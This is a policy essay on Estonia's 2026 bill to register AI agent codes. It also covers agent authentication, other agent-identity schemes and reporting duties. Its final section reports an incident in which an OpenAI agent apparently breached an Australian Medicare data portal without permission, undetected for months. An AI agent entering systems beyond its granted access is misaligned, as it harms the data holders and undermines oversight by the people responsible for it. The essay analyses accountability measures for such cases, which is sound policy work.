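The Estonian government originally planned to let people and companies register several agents each, but by October it had scaled this back. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that at first only individuals will be able to register, with one agent code per person, and that the government will see how this works before going further.

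Starting small is reasonable for something no country has tried. But leaving out companies excludes many of the agents with the most authority, such as those that place orders or file tax returns for a business. A factory that hadn't been paid would more likely be dealing with a company's agent than with a personal shopping assistant.

The ministry allowed 12 days for comments on its draft, and practitioners, lawyers and state agencies all criticised it, according to Delovye Vedomosti, a Russian-language Estonian business newspaper. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared. It warned that the draft could be dangerous if adopted as written and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry approved it by the deadline, but the State Chancellery, which supports the prime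 minister's office, did.

Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, raised the most important objection, that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent also needs a way to prove that it is the one using the code, and a way to sign, both about as strong as an Estonian ID card. Otherwise people may give broad authority to something that is easier to impersonate than they are, and a thief will attack the agent instead of the owner.

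Cybernetica supplies technology for Smart-ID, one of the country's main phone-based identity services, so it has a commercial interest in strong authentication, but Ansper is still right. A personal code can be public because people prove their identity with the card and passcodes. Without equally good authentication, an agent code would only name an agent and wouldn't prove that the agent using it is the one it names.

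An AI agent's key is harder to protect than a person's ID card. A PIN protects an ID card only if someone keeps the PIN off the computer, but an agent that works overnight must be able to use its key without a human present. A hacker who takes over the computer can then use the key too. Narrow permissions limit the damage, and a bank can ask the owner to approve large transactions, but an agent is less useful if it needs approval every few minutes.

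Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026. *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the bill would amend the Public Information Act so that people could register an agent code. According to Delovye Vedomosti, the stated aim is to distinguish a person's actions from an agent's and to ensure that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and linked to a particular person. Registration can provide that link, but safety and control depend on permissions and security. The newspaper reports that supporters call the plan a bold step and critics call it a publicity stunt.

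Parliament has yet to approve the bill and has little time left to do so. The current parliament began its last autumn session on 14 September (Daily Baltic, *Estonian parliament opens final autumn session*, 2026). An election is due in March 2027, and a bill left unfinished would have to start again in the new parliament.

Public services also need a way to check what an agent may do. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million project, from May 2026 to April 2028, to work out how. It separates permission to read information from permission to act on it, and treats a legal signature as a further step. An agent allowed to read a medical record should not automatically be able to change it, and one allowed to fill in a permit application may still need a human to sign.

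If parliament passes the bill quickly, Estonians could have agent codes well before most public services agree on how to handle them. Codes that few services recognise would do little harm, but they would support critics' claim that the plan is a stunt.

### Authority instead of ability

Under Estonia's scheme, an Estonian would register an agent code when a machine was going to act in their name, whatever model it used. The scheme has no capability threshold, whereas the American and European laws on frontier models start with a threshold for training compute, and the rules for drones start with one for weight. A simple program that pays bills could use a code, but a frontier model that helps a chemist plan experiments would not need one unless it also acted for the chemist in an official or commercial system.

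This scheme avoids most of the problems with compute thresholds. Nobody has to estimate how many operations it took to train a model, and developers gain nothing by training one just below the threshold. The scheme also doesn't become outdated when small models improve, because permission to spend €150 is the same whichever model has it.

An agent code would be a poor way to find dangerous models. People who use a model to design a weapon or break into a computer do not seek the target's permission, so they would have no reason to show a code. The code can help with disputes over what an owner authorised, but a government worried about a model's abilities would also need a register of models.

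Registration is also voluntary, so an owner can keep sharing a login with an agent, and the bank will still see only the owner. A law could require banks and shops to turn away agents without codes, much as Hadfield would require businesses to turn away unregistered models. That would work only if they could recognise agents whose owners had not identified them. Convenience is probably the better incentive, because an owner with a code could set a spending limit and would not have to hand over a password.

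A widely used agent code would also create a privacy problem. If every shop recorded it, as Estonian companies record personal codes on invoices, somebody who combined the shops' records could see much of what a person's agents had bought and looked up. Chan and colleagues' session identifiers would reveal less, because a new one for each job is harder to connect to the last. A government could combine the two approaches by giving shops temporary numbers that nobody outside the register could match to an owner, though the officials running it still could.

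### Other schemes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper in February 2026 on how organisations could identify software agents and control what they are allowed to do. It builds on existing standards that let one program log in to another, and mainly covers agents inside an organisation. Identifying these agents is easier than the problem Estonia faces, because an organisation can decide which agents to let into its own systems and keep a list of them.

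Websites can already identify some AI agents without a government register. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent puts a digital signature on its requests to websites, so a site can check that the visitor is OpenAI's agent before letting it in. The signature does not reveal which customer sent the agent.

The technology chief of the US intelligence agencies has called for agents to have "birth certificates". A record of who created an agent, and when, would help an investigator. But an owner can copy an agent, give it a new model and change its instructions in an afternoon. Unlike a child's birth certificate, an agent's would soon be out of date unless it also recorded these changes.

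A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, also proposes an agent register. It is an individual draft, which anyone may submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Such drafts expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them, and many never become standards.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia is a useful test because the agent had no permission to enter the system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the Australian technology publication Information Age, reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

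Estonia's code would have made no difference, because it is meant for a person's own agent, acting within limits that the person has set and the service can check. Nobody at Medicare had given OpenAI's agent any authority, so there were no such limits to check.

An identifier like the one Chan and colleagues propose might have helped if the agent's requests had carried one and the portal had recorded it. Staff would still have had to notice something odd, but they could then have called OpenAI that day and asked about the exact session. The identifier would also have to be outside the agent's control, because an agent that gets in with a stolen password can leave out its identifier, just as a pilot can switch off a transponder. OpenAI could attach the identifier where traffic leaves its network.

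A reporting duty would have done more to shorten the delay, which lasted somewhere between two and four months. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to notify mainly on the organisation that holds the data, and that organisation cannot report a breach it doesn't know about. A better rule for this case would require the company running an agent to tell a system's owner within about three days of finding out that the agent had entered the system without permission. But if the company took weeks to find the breach in its own records, the victim would still wait weeks.

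New York's 72-hour rule would probably not have filled the gap even if it had been in force. It covers incidents that involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, and an intrusion with minor direct effects may involve none of these. Any report would also have gone to New York officials, who would have had to decide whether to tell Australia.

An identifier or a reporting duty would not have kept the agent out of the portal. That would have taken better security at Medicare, or tighter limits at OpenAI on what the agent could reach. Australian officials could easily have found OpenAI, a large company with an address and lawyers, in June if they had known there was anything to ask about. The main difficulty was therefore different from that of Hadfield's unpaid supplier, who worries about finding whoever is responsible for an agent.
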